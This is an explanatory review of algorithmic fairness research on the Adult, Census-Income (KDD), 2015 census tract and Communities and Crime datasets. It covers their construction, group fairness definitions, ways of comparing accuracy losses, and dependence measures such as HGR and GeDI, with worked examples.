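# Accuracy and fairness on the Adult, Communities and Crime, and Census Income datasets: what published results show

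## What is in these datasets, and what does it mean for a model to be fair on them?

Fair machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies how a model's predictions differ between groups of people and how to reduce those differences. In most experiments, researchers train a model on a public dataset to predict one column (the target) from the others (the features). They measure how accurate the predictions are and how much they depend on a protected attribute, which is a characteristic such as sex, race or age that predictions should not depend on in some specified way. Then they retrain the model under a fairness constraint, a numerical limit on that dependence, and report how much accuracy the model lost.

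Much of this research uses the same few datasets. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 558 papers from 2014 to 2021 and found the Adult dataset in 118 of them, more than any other. Communities and Crime came fourth, with 26. The names "Census" and "Census Income" also appear often, and they refer to three different datasets. For instance, *Robust Non-Linear Correlations via Polynomial Regression* (Giuliani and Lombardi, 2025) tests one method on Adult, on Communities and Crime, and on a table it calls "Census", which is not what a reader would get by downloading "Census Income".

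### Adult

Each row of Adult describes one person who answered the Current Population Survey, a US Census Bureau household survey, in March 1994. Barry Becker extracted the rows, keeping only people over 16 with some working hours and an adjusted gross income above $100. In 1996, he and Ronny Kohavi donated the data to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public archive. The repository's *Adult* (1996) has 48,842 rows and 14 features, including age, education, occupation, marital status, weekly working hours, race and sex.

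The target is a yes-or-no label for income above $50,000. According to Silicon Graphics's original notes, 23.93% of rows are above that threshold. The threshold is arbitrary, and *Retiring Adult* (2021) compares fairness methods at different thresholds.

About 7% of the rows lack a value for work class, occupation or native country. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) drops those rows and keeps 45,222 people. Other researchers keep every row or don't say how they handle missing values. The income figures are also noisy because people tend to under-report income in household surveys. Fabris and colleagues also call the prediction task contrived, which seems reasonable because few institutions need to use someone's marital status to predict whether they earn more than $50,000.

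The fnlwgt column holds a survey weight rather than a characteristic of the person, according to the notes from Silicon Graphics, though Fabris and colleagues find its precise meaning unclear. The Census Bureau sets these weights so that weighted counts match its population estimates by state, age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. Le Quy and colleagues discard the column, following earlier papers. Without the weights, results on Adult describe the rows in the file and are not estimates for American workers in 1994.

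The usual protected attributes are sex, race and age. Adult is interesting for fairness research because the positive label is so unevenly spread across the groups they define. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the positive label. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports base rates of 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women, and 25.4% for white people and 15.3% for everyone else. *FairTest* (2015) reports nearly the same figures by sex, 30% and 11%, on half of the data.

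*FairTest* gives a finer breakdown by race. About 12% of Black people in the data have the high-income label, compared with 25% of white people and 27% of Asian people. Researchers typically recode race as white or non-white, which combines the groups with the highest and lowest of these three rates. A model could then treat non-white people the same as white people on average while treating the groups within the non-white category very differently from one another. Papers also handle age differently, so two results described as "Adult, with age protected" may not measure the same thing. Le Quy and colleagues compare people aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* divides people at age 40, and Giuliani and Lombardi leave age as a number.

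### Three datasets called Census

The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists the Adult files twice. The second entry, *Census Income* (1996), has the same donation date, number of rows and files, including one named adult.data. So the "Census Income" results in *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) are results on Adult.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000) is a separate dataset with almost the same name (KDD is short for knowledge discovery in databases). It holds 299,285 records and 41 variables from the 1994 and 1995 Current Population Surveys. The label again marks income above $50,000, but it is based on total personal income, whereas Becker and Kohavi used adjusted gross income for Adult. The repository warns that the two labels may therefore behave differently. It also tells users to apply the survey weights when drawing conclusions and never to feed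 the weights to a classifier.

More than half of these records have a missing value. Le Quy and colleagues remove four migration columns, where missing values are especially common, and end up with 284,556 records. Only about 6% of those have the positive label (10.0% of the men and 2.5% of the women). Part of the difference from Adult must come from the ages covered, since Census-Income (KDD) includes people from age 0, and the youngest are too young to earn $50,000.

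The remaining "Census" dataset describes census tracts, not individuals. Tracts are small areas with about 5,000 residents each. *US Census Demographic Data*, compiled by the user muonneutrino on the data-sharing site Kaggle, covers 74,001 tracts from the 2015 American Community Survey, with 37 columns on population, income, jobs and commuting. *Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features* (2019) uses an extract of the same survey with 37 features and about 74,000 tracts. Its target is the share of children in poverty, and its protected attribute is the share of women among residents. Giuliani and Lombardi use the same target but make the tract's income the protected attribute. This makes fairness much harder to achieve, because income and child poverty measure nearly the same thing.

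The income datasets come from the Current Population Survey and the American Community Survey, which are sample surveys, not censuses. Communities and Crime uses data from the 1990 census.

### Communities and Crime

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009) has one row for each of 1,994 American communities. Michael Redmond built it by combining the 1990 census with a 1990 survey of police departments and the FBI's crime figures for 1995. Apart from identifiers such as the community's name, it has 122 features, covering income, family structure, housing, immigration, race and policing. The target is the number of murders, rapes, robberies and assaults per 100,000 residents. Predicting this number is a regression task, whereas predicting Adult's yes-or-no label is classification.

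Many values are missing from the file. The police survey covered departments with at least 100 officers and a random sample of smaller ones, so 22 policing columns are empty for 1,675 of the 1,994 communities. *Us crime* (Redmond, 2014) reports that 1,871 rows have at least one missing value. Dropping incomplete rows, as people do with Adult, would leave 123 communities, so researchers drop columns instead. The version in the R package fairml, *Communities and Crime Data Set*, has 1,969 rows and 104 variables.

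A few states disagreed about how to count rapes, which left their towns without a usable violent crime figure, so Redmond excluded those towns from the dataset. Many were in Minnesota, Illinois and Michigan. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime Unnormalized* (2011) also repeats the FBI's caution that it is too simple to judge communities by these data. For example, a town with many visitors will have a high crime rate per resident.

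Redmond also rescaled every numerical column to run from 0 to 1, and set all values more than three standard deviations above the mean to 1. This has led to some odd definitions. According to Le Quy and colleagues, researchers usually divide the dataset into two racial groups by calling a community "Black" if its rescaled share of Black residents exceeds 0.06. That gives 1,038 Black communities and 956 others.

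A rescaled value of 0.06 means that about 3% of a community's residents are Black. In the unscaled version, which has 2,215 places, the mean share of Black residents is 9.3% and the standard deviation is 14.2 points. A rescaled value of 1 corresponds to about 52%, three standard deviations above the mean, so 0.06 corresponds to about 3%. The medians, 0.06 in the rescaled column and 2.87% in the raw one, are consistent with this. A "Black" community in these experiments can therefore be a town where 96% of the residents are not Black. Le Quy and colleagues write that 94.3% of the high-crime communities are "dominated by blacks", but their calculation shows only that Black residents make up more than about 3% of the population in 94.3% of them.

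The definition of "high-crime" also varies. Many papers turn the crime rate into a yes-or-no label so that they can use classification methods. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) sets the threshold at the 70th percentile, which makes about 30% of communities positive. Le Quy and colleagues follow a paper by the same research group but set the threshold at a rescaled crime rate of 0.7, which makes 122 communities, or 6.1%, positive. *Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* labels the 70% of communities with the highest rates as positive. These are three different prediction tasks on the same data, so their accuracies are not comparable.

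The choice of protected attribute also varies. fairml lists the share of Black residents together with the share of foreign-born residents, Giuliani and Lombardi use the share of white residents, and *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) uses twelve columns of racial statistics together.

| Dataset | One row is | Rows | Data from | Target | Common protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
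| Adult, also "Census Income" | a person | 48,842 | 1994 | income above $50,000 | sex, race, age |
| Census-Income (KDD) | a person | 299,285 | 1994–1995 | income above $50,000 | sex, race |
| 2015 US Census table | a census tract | 74,001 | 2015 | share of children in poverty | income, share of women |
| Communities and Crime | a community | 1,994 | 1990 and 1995 | violent crimes per 100,000 residents | share of Black or white residents |

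### Three definitions of group fairness

Most experiments on these datasets use one of three definitions of fairness, all of which compare rates between groups. In these definitions, Y is the true label, Ŷ is the model's prediction, and S is the protected attribute, with groups a and b.

Demographic parity, which some authors call statistical parity, requires that positive predictions be equally common in both groups:

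P(Ŷ = 1 | S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = b)

Equal opportunity looks only at people whose true label is positive. It requires the same true positive rate in each group, meaning the same share of those people with a positive prediction:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, S = b)

Equalized odds requires this and also the same false positive rate, which is the share of truly negative people with a positive prediction.

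Here is an invented example with 300 people. Its proportions are roughly those of men and women in Adult.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 100 |
| Truly positive | 60 | 10 |
| Truly positive, with a positive prediction | 42 | 5 |
| Truly negative | 140 | 90 |
| Truly negative, with a positive prediction | 14 | 3 |
| Base rate | 30% | 10% |
| Rate of positive predictions | 28% | 8% |
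| True positive rate | 70% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 3.3% |

This model classifies 260 of the 300 people correctly but fails all three definitions of fairness. The two groups' positive prediction rates differ by 20 percentage points, as do their true positive rates. Le Quy and colleagues measure equalized odds by adding the gaps in true positive and false positive rates, which here gives 0.20 + 0.067, or about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 2.

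Now suppose the researchers lower the threshold for group B so that 7 of its 10 truly positive members and 9 of its 90 truly negative members get a positive prediction. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%, so equalized odds holds, and therefore so does equal opportunity. The model classifies 256 people correctly. Demographic parity still fails, because 28% of group A but only 16% of group B get a positive prediction.

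To reach parity without changing the predictions for group A, the model must make 28 positive predictions in group B, which has only 10 truly positive members. Even if the model identifies all 10, the other 18 predictions are wrong, which raises group B's false positive rate to 20% and violates equalized odds again. The model now classifies at most 250 people correctly.

The conflict is not an accident of these numbers. A group's rate of positive predictions equals TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where p is the base rate and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. If both groups share the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's rate from the other's leaves

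gap = (TPR − FPR) × (p_a − p_b)

In the example this is 0.6 × 0.2, the 12 points found above. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, which means the predictions carry no information about the label. On Adult the base rates of men and women differ by 19.5 points, so no useful model can satisfy both definitions. A model that predicted every label correctly would satisfy equalized odds. To satisfy demographic parity with the fewest errors, it would have to give false positive predictions to 19.5% of the women, or about 6.5% of all rows.

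Le Quy and colleagues criticize demographic parity for ignoring the true labels, and present equalized odds as the solution. Their objection is strong when the labels are accurate, but equalized odds assumes that they are. Fabris and colleagues point out, about a dataset of criminal defendants, that equal true positive rates mean little if label noise depends on race.

Even within one definition of fairness, the choice of measure can change which dataset looks more unequal. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) prefers disparate impact, which is usually a ratio of the two groups' rates rather than a difference. If the labels themselves are treated as predictions, Adult is more unequal by difference, with a gap of 19.5 percentage points between men and women against 7.5 in Census-Income (KDD). Census-Income (KDD) is more unequal by ratio, since men have the high-income label 4 times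 as often as women there and 2.8 times as often in Adult.

For a numerical target, such as a crime rate, a weaker form of demographic parity requires only equal average predictions across groups. When the protected attribute is itself a number, there are no groups to compare, so researchers use measures that resemble correlations. In Communities and Crime, every measure compares places, so equal predictions for two sets of towns do not guarantee fair treatment for any person who lives in them.

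### Why deleting the protected column is not enough

Removing the sex or race column before training does not make a model fair, because other columns, called proxies, carry the same information. In Adult, for example, the "relationship" column includes the values "Husband" and "Wife", so a model trained without the sex column can still infer the sex of many people in the file. *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants* (2023) makes the general point that proxies let group-blind models tell privileged from unprivileged groups.

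In Communities and Crime, the best predictors of the crime rate are also proxies for race. The columns that correlate most strongly with the crime rate are the share of children living with two parents (−0.74) and the share of children born to parents who never married (0.74). The share of Black residents has a correlation of 0.63. Le Quy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network, a graph of which columns depend on which, and it links both family columns directly to race and to crime. One could delete the proxies too, but Le Quy and colleagues warn that removing every correlated feature may leave the data nearly useless for prediction.

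*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) treats ten demographic columns on race, age, foreign birth and English proficiency as protected. It removes all ten from the features, along with the fields that refer directly to race or immigration, such as income per head within a racial group. The remaining 72 columns are still related closely enough to the protected ones to produce a trade-off between error and fairness, which the paper plots.

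Proxies explain only part of the dependence, because accurate predictions also depend on group membership when base rates differ. A perfectly accurate model of Adult would give a positive prediction to 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women whatever columns it used, because those are the shares with positive labels. To get demographic parity on such data, researchers have to deliberately make some of the model's predictions differ from the labels.

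### Constraints, held-out data and the trade-off curve

They do this with a fairness constraint. The researcher picks a measure, such as the gap in positive predictions, and sets a maximum value for it, τ. A smaller τ makes the constraint stricter. The first model in the example above has a gap of 0.20, so with τ = 0.05 it violates the constraint by 0.15.

A model can meet a fairness constraint on its training data and miss it on new data, so careful authors check both accuracy and fairness on held-out data, meaning rows they did not use to fit the model. On Communities and Crime, Giuliani and Lombardi limited a correlation-like measure to 0.3. With one version of their method, the measure averaged 0.28 on the training communities and 0.37 on the held-out ones. On Adult, which has many more rows, the limit was 0.2, and the same version scored 0.19 on both the training and held-out data.

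Adult comes with a fixed split of 32,561 training rows and 16,281 test rows. Small datasets need more care because one unlucky split can distort the result. Giuliani and Lombardi use five-fold cross-validation, which means cutting the data into five parts, training five times with a different part held out each time, and averaging the five results.

Under the definitions of Le Quy and colleagues, 115 of the 122 high-crime communities count as Black and seven do not. Splitting the data into five parts for cross-validation leaves only one or two of those seven in each part. A true positive rate computed on two communities can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so equal opportunity cannot really be measured in this set-up, however good the method.

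Training a model at one constraint level τ gives one accuracy and one fairness level. Researchers retrain the model at many values of τ and plot the resulting pairs as a trade-off curve. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*, for example, uses 20 values from 0.001 to 1, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale so that strict constraints get as many points as loose ones. When two methods share a plot, the better one at a given fairness level is the one with higher accuracy. The curves may cross, so the better method can differ between fairness levels. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* plots results on held-out communities, with a line for the median over five random splits and a band for the middle half of the results. At very loose constraint levels the methods have similar errors, as expected when the constraint has little effect.

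A model that predicts "no" for everybody meets all three definitions of fairness exactly, because it makes no positive predictions in any group. On Adult it is also right about 76% of the time, because 76% of the labels are "no". The best algorithm that Silicon Graphics listed in 1996, which had no fairness constraint, reached about 86%. Meeting even a strict fairness constraint on Adult therefore need not lower accuracy by more than about ten points.

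## What do accuracy, AUC and R squared measure, and can losses in them be compared?

The ten-point limit on Adult applies only to accuracy. Papers also report the performance lost to fairness as a fall in AUC or R squared, or as a rise in mean squared error. Converting a loss in one of these measures into a loss in another requires more information about the model and the data.

### Accuracy and the trivial predictor

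Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the label:

accuracy = correct predictions / all predictions

A trivial predictor gives everyone the same answer. On a yes-no task, the best trivial predictor always gives the more common label, so its accuracy is that label's share of the rows. On Adult that label is "no", and its share is the 76% mentioned above, or 75.2% if researchers drop the rows with missing values. A model with 85% accuracy is therefore about nine points better than a rule that uses no information about anyone.

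Whether an accuracy is good depends on how researchers define the label. In Communities and Crime, if the top 30% of communities count as high-crime, always answering "low crime" is right 70% of the time. Under the definition that Le Quy and colleagues use, it is right 93.9% of the time. A model with 90% accuracy is therefore 20 points better than always answering "low crime" under the first definition and 3.9 points worse under the second.

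Few papers report the accuracy of a constant predictor. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) looked at 308 studies that compared a fairness method with something else. Of these, 254 compared it with the original, unconstrained model, but only four included a constant predictor. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) includes one, on the grounds that it achieves perfect fairness. Readers of most other papers have to work out the constant predictor's accuracy themselves.

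### AUC measures ranking

Most classifiers first give each person a score, and researchers turn the scores into yes-no predictions by choosing a cut-off, often 0.5. AUC does not depend on the cut-off. To compute it, take every possible pair of one truly positive and one truly negative person, and count how often the positive person has the higher score:

AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (positives × negatives)

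AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve, called the ROC curve, plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the cut-off moves from the highest score to the lowest. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. A trivial predictor gives everyone the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 whatever the base rate.

Here is an invented example with ten people and their scores.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative |
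|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.90, 0.80, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.20 |
| Group B | 0.70 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.15, 0.05 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, three people in group A and one in group B get a positive prediction. The model is wrong about the two people in group A with scores of 0.40 and 0.60, so its accuracy is 80%. There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one positive and one negative person, and 22 of them are in the right order. The other two are in the wrong order because the positive person with a score of 0.40 ranks below two negative people. The AUC is 22/24, or 0.917.

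Now suppose the researchers add 0.20 to every score in group B to achieve demographic parity. Three people in each group then score above the 0.5 cut-off, so parity holds. Two of group B's negative members have moved above the cut-off, so accuracy falls by 20 points to 60%, which is what a trivial predictor would get. But only one more pair is in the wrong order, so the AUC falls by 0.042 to 21/24, or 0.875.

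Moving the cut-off on these adjusted scores changes both accuracy and parity:

| Cut-off | Positive predictions in A | Positive predictions in B | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0.875 |
| 0.70 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 90% | 0.875 |
| 0.85 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 0.875 |

With a cut-off of 0.85, the model satisfies demographic parity and is as accurate as the original model was with a cut-off of 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.70, it is more accurate but does not satisfy demographic parity.

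A model can also lose accuracy without losing any AUC. If the researchers instead halve all ten original scores, the order doesn't change, so AUC stays at 0.917. But every score is now below 0.5, so nobody gets a positive prediction, accuracy falls to 60%, and demographic parity holds exactly. Researchers who measured performance by AUC and fairness at a cut-off of 0.5 would report perfect fairness with no loss of performance, even though the model's predictions at that cut-off are useless.

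Conversely, reordering people on the same side of the cut-off can change the AUC without changing the accuracy, as Cortes and Mohri point out in *AUC Optimization vs. Error Rate Minimization*. They prove that AUC rises with accuracy on average, but that models with the same accuracy can have noticeably different AUCs, especially when one label is much more common. In their comparison on the Yeast dataset, one algorithm had 71.1% accuracy and an AUC of 0.733, while another, designed for ranking, had 45.3% accuracy and an AUC of 0.785. The ranking algorithm's accuracy was far below the 68.8% that a trivial predictor would get.

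### Fairness at one cut-off or at all of them

Vummintala, Das and Gujar (2024) note in *FROC* that demographic parity and equalized odds usually apply at a single cut-off. Their method limits the distance between the two groups' ROC curves at every point, and they measure the resulting loss in AUC. This way, at least, neither the fairness measure nor the performance measure depends on a single cut-off.

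*Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* (2021) measures fairness with an AUC, using the protected attribute in place of the label. A value of 0.5 means neither group tends to have higher scores. In the example with ten people, this AUC falls from 0.76 for the original scores to 0.54 after the change to group B, so the groups' scores are much closer but not quite balanced.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, propose averaging the gap in positive prediction rates over all cut-offs. In one experiment on Adult, they trained a model to give men and women similar average scores. The difference in average scores fell from 25.9 points to 1.3, but the difference in positive prediction rates fell only from 21.8 points to 15.6. Both differences are common measures of demographic parity, and the model looks almost perfectly fair by the first but quite unfair by the second.

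### Mean squared error and R squared

When the target is a number, such as a crime rate, predictions are rarely exactly right, so researchers measure how far off they are. Let y be the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values:

MSE = average of (y − ŷ)²

R² = 1 − MSE / average of (y − ȳ)²

The denominator in the second formula is the variance of the target. It is also the MSE of a predictor that predicts the average value for every case, so that predictor has an R squared of 0.

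Suppose four towns have 2, 4, 6 and 8 violent crimes per 1,000 residents, and a model predicts 3, 4, 5 and 8. The squared errors are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so the MSE is 0.5. The variance of the actual rates is 5, which gives an R squared of 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9.

R squared can be negative on held-out data. If a model trained on towns with more crime predicts 7 for all four of these towns, its MSE is 9 and its R squared is −0.8. Even predicting the training average for every town usually gives an R squared slightly below zero, because that average differs slightly from the average in the new data. So we should expect a slightly negative R squared when a strict fairness constraint pushes a model towards a constant prediction.

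R squared also depends on how much the target varies. If the four towns had crime rates of 4, 5, 5 and 6, the variance would be only 0.5. A model with the same MSE as before would then have an R squared of 0, although its errors were no larger.

MSE depends on the units. Counting crimes per 100,000 residents instead of per 1,000 multiplies the MSE by 10,000 and leaves R squared unchanged. An MSE for the rescaled crime column in Communities and Crime therefore can't be compared with one for the raw crime rates. Comparing R squared is safer, but not entirely safe, because Redmond also capped the extreme values, which changes both the errors and the variance.

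### Why the losses have no common scale

Suppose one paper reports that making a model fairer lowered its AUC by 0.03 on Adult, and another reports that it lowered R squared by 0.3 on Communities and Crime. We can't conclude that the second loss is ten times as large, because the two numbers measure different things. The fall in AUC means that 3 more in every 100 positive-negative pairs are in the wrong order. The fall in R squared means that the mean squared error rose by 30% of the target's variance, and a few towns with very bad predictions could account for most of that increase.

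Expressing each loss as a percentage of the model's advantage over a trivial predictor makes the loss easier to interpret, but it doesn't make losses in different measures comparable. If AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87, the model lost 7.5% of its advantage over the trivial predictor's 0.5. If R squared fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the model lost half of its advantage over the trivial predictor's 0. In the example with ten people, adding 0.20 to group B's scores removed all of the model's advantage in accuracy but only a tenth of its advantage in AUC. Both losses came from the same change to the same model, so they differed only because of the choice of measure.

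A better solution is to use the same measure on both tasks. *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) did this for six datasets, including Adult and Communities and Crime. For yes-no labels, it treated the model's predicted probability as a numerical prediction of the label, coded as 0 or 1, and computed the MSE. For example, a predicted probability of 0.8 for someone with a positive label gives a squared error of 0.04. On Adult, the constant prediction with the lowest MSE is 0.239, the share of positive labels, and its MSE is 0.182.

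### Ways to normalize a loss

Even a loss in a single measure can be expressed in several ways. The simplest is the number of points lost. Many papers instead divide those points by the unconstrained model's score. A third option is to divide them by the unconstrained model's gain over a trivial predictor.

Berk and colleagues use a ratio of errors, which they call the price of fairness. They introduced it because the scales of their unfairness measures differed so much between datasets that the trade-off curves were hard to compare. If U is the unfairness of the unconstrained model and α is a number between 0 and 1, then

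PoF(α) = lowest MSE with unfairness at most α × U / MSE of the unconstrained model

A price of 1 means that fairness did not raise the error, and a price of 1.2 means that it raised the error by 20%. For yes-no predictions, the squared error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the MSE is the share of predictions that are wrong.

The table below shows all four applied to an invented result, on the assumption that both constrained models are the best available at the same value of α.

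| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial accuracy | 76% | 94% |
| Unconstrained accuracy | 85% | 96% |
| Constrained accuracy | 82% | 94.8% |
| Points lost | 3 | 1.2 |
| Share of unconstrained accuracy lost | 3.5% | 1.25% |
| Share of gain over trivial predictor lost | 33% | 60% |
| Price of fairness | 1.20 | 1.30 |

The loss from the fairness constraint was larger on dataset 1 by the first two measures and on dataset 2 by the last two. Points lost is the right measure of how many more people will get a wrong prediction. The share of the gain is better for judging how much of what the model learned remains under the constraint. The share of unconstrained accuracy is harder to justify, because most of that accuracy was available without a model. R squared avoids this problem because its trivial score is 0, which makes the two shares equal.

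A constant prediction is perfectly fair under all of the measures that Berk and colleagues use, so the price of fairness can't exceed the MSE of the best constant divided by the MSE of the unconstrained model. This ratio equals 1/(1 − R²), where R² is that of the unconstrained model. The highest possible price is 2.5 if R² is 0.6, but only 1.25 if it is 0.2. The price can therefore be low on a dataset simply because the features don't predict the target well. The fairness constraint is also relative to the unconstrained model's unfairness. With α = 0.1, an unfairness of 0.20 has to fall to 0.02, while an unfairness of 0.05 has to fall to 0.005.

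Some papers compare fairness methods only with one another. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) plots other methods' losses as percentage differences from its own method's loss. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) reports "about a 1% loss in accuracy" relative to the best baselines. These figures help readers choose a method, but they do not show how much performance each method loses relative to an unconstrained model.

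Normalization also changes how losses compare in real results. Han and colleagues tested adversarial training, which trains a second network to predict a person's group from the model's output and trains the model to prevent this. With sex as the protected attribute, they report that accuracy fell by 10.73% of its unconstrained value on Adult and by 1.24% on Census-Income (KDD). The trivial predictor's accuracy is about 75.2% on Adult and 93.9% on Census-Income (KDD). The model therefore lost about nine tenths of its gain over the trivial predictor on Adult, while on Census-Income (KDD) it lost all of its gain and scored slightly below the trivial predictor.

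Fairea, a benchmarking tool, tests whether a method does better than randomly altering the predictions. *Towards Better Fairness-Utility Trade-off* (2023) describes how it plots the accuracy and fairness of the original model alongside those of copies with randomly altered predictions. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) used Fairea to judge 17 methods against copies in which some predictions were replaced with the more common label. On average, replacing half of the predictions this way halves both the gap in positive predictions and the gain over the trivial predictor. A method that halves the gap should therefore lose less than half of the gain.

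Adversarial training removed about 99% of the gap on Adult and lost 89% of the gain, so it did somewhat better than random replacement. On Census-Income (KDD), it removed 93% of the gap but lost more than the whole gain, so random replacement would have done better.

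## How is a fairness requirement built into a linear model or a neural network?

To train a model under a fairness constraint, researchers need a measure of unfairness that the training algorithm can compute and reduce. HGR, GeDI and DPVar are three measures that work when the protected attribute is a number, such as a person's age or a town's share of white residents. They respond to different kinds of variation, so a model can look fair by one and unfair by another.

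### HGR, the largest possible correlation

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation measures how close the relationship between two variables is to a straight line, and it can miss other relationships entirely. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and y = x², then x determines y completely, but their Pearson correlation is 0.

The Hirschfeld-Gebelein-Rényi coefficient, or HGR, solves this by transforming both variables first. For a protected attribute Z and predictions Ŷ,

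HGR(Z, Ŷ) = the largest value of ρ(f(Z), g(Ŷ)) over all functions f and g

where ρ is the Pearson correlation. In the example above, squaring x gives a correlation of 1, so HGR is 1. HGR always lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 only if the two variables are independent. An HGR of 0 is therefore the same thing as demographic parity in its full form. When both variables have only two values, transforming them changes nothing, and HGR is the absolute Pearson correlation. For the invented model with 300 people and a gap of 0.20 in positive predictions, it is 0.23.

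This definition assumes that we know the full distribution of both variables. Researchers only have a sample, and on a sample the definition breaks down. Here are four invented towns:

| | Share of Black residents | Predicted violent crimes per 1,000 residents |
|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 10% | 3 |
| Town 2 | 20% | 5 |
| Town 3 | 30% | 4 |
| Town 4 | 40% | 8 |

The Pearson correlation is 0.84. But f can be any function, so we can choose one that turns 10% into 3, 20% into 5, 30% into 4 and 40% into 8. The transformed shares then equal the predictions, and the correlation is 1. Giuliani, Misino and Lombardi (2023) point out in *Generalized Disparate Impact for Configurable Fairness Solutions in ML* that this works whenever every row has a different protected value, even if the predictions are random numbers. It also works in reverse, because even though many people in Adult have the same age,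 g can turn each score into that person's age if every score is different.

### Three ways to estimate HGR

To get a useful number from a sample, researchers have to restrict f and g. The first approach starts with variables that have a limited number of values. It uses a matrix in which each entry is the probability of a pair of values divided by the square root of the product of their separate probabilities. The largest singular value of this matrix is always 1, and the second largest is the HGR. *A Maximal Correlation Approach to Imposing Fairness in Machine Learning* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2020) uses this result to train fair models on discrete data without gradient descent.

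For continuous variables, Mary and colleagues (2019) estimate the probabilities with kernel density estimation, which replaces each data point with a smooth bump and adds up the bumps. During training they reduce the sum of the squares of all the singular values except the first. This sum, the χ² divergence, is at least as large as HGR squared, so HGR is small whenever the sum is small. The two are close only when the dependence is weak. For two normally distributed variables with a correlation of 0.3, HGR squared is 0.09 and the χ² divergence is 0.099, but with a correlation of 0.9 they are 0.81 and 4.26. The estimate also depends on the width of the bumps, and Giuliani and Lombardi found that it was often too low on artificial data.

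*Fairness-Aware Neural Rényi Minimization for Continuous Features* uses two neural networks as f and g, one to transform the predictions and the other to transform the protected attribute. The algorithm rescales both outputs to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplies them row by row, and averages the products to get a correlation. It then uses a form of adversarial training, adjusting the two networks to increase this correlation while the main network learns to make predictions that reduce it.

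In the paper's tests on artificial data with added noise, this method gave higher estimates than its competitors. The paper treats the highest estimate as the most accurate, on the grounds that two networks with a limited choice of functions can't exceed the true maximum. But that maximum is the sample's HGR, which is 1 for data like the four towns, so an estimate can stay below it and still be far above the population's HGR. Giuliani and Lombardi found this problem on noisy points arranged in a circle. The two networks overestimated the correlation, and their transformations did not produce the same correlation on new points from the same distribution. The networks' estimates also changed considerably from one random seed to another.

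Giuliani and Lombardi's method restricts f and g to polynomials. Researchers choose the degree of each polynomial, and a higher degree never lowers the estimate. On Adult, Communities and Crime, and the 2015 census table, Giuliani and Lombardi found that degrees above about 3 made little difference. The method gives the same answer every time. They also propose a version that transforms only one variable at a time and keeps the larger of the two correlations. This version is nearly 100 times as fast because it only solves a least-squares problem, but it fails when the data lie on a circle, where neither variable is a function of the other.

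### GeDI, a slope instead of a correlation

All of these estimators are limited because HGR does not depend on the size of the differences between predictions. Suppose a model moves each of the four towns' predictions halfway to their average of 5, giving 4, 5, 4.5 and 6.5. This halves the differences between the towns but leaves every correlation, and therefore HGR, unchanged.

Giuliani and colleagues proposed Generalized Disparate Impact, or GeDI, partly for this reason. The researcher first chooses some functions of the protected attribute x, called a kernel, such as x, x² and x³. GeDI measures how strongly the best combination of them predicts y, the model's output. Formally, let F = α₁f₁(x) + … + αₖfₖ(x), with |α₁| + … + |αₖ| = 1, and choose the weights α and a number d to minimize

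average of [d × (F − mean of F) − (y − mean of y)]²

GeDI is the absolute value of d. We need the condition on the weights because otherwise we could double every α, halve d and get the same fit.

A first-order kernel contains only x itself, so F = x. Multiplying out the square gives

d² × var(x) − 2d × cov(x, y) + var(y)

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to d is zero, which means 2d × var(x) = 2 × cov(x, y). Therefore

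GeDI = |cov(x, y) / var(x)|

This is the slope of the ordinary regression line. For the four towns, the covariance is 0.175 and the variance of the shares is 0.0125, so GeDI is 14. A town whose share of Black residents is 10 percentage points higher therefore tends to have a prediction 1.4 crimes per 1,000 higher. Moving the predictions halfway to their average reduces GeDI to 7. If x is 0 for one group and 1 for the other, the slope is the difference between the groups' average predictions, which for yes-no predictions is the usual demographic parity gap.

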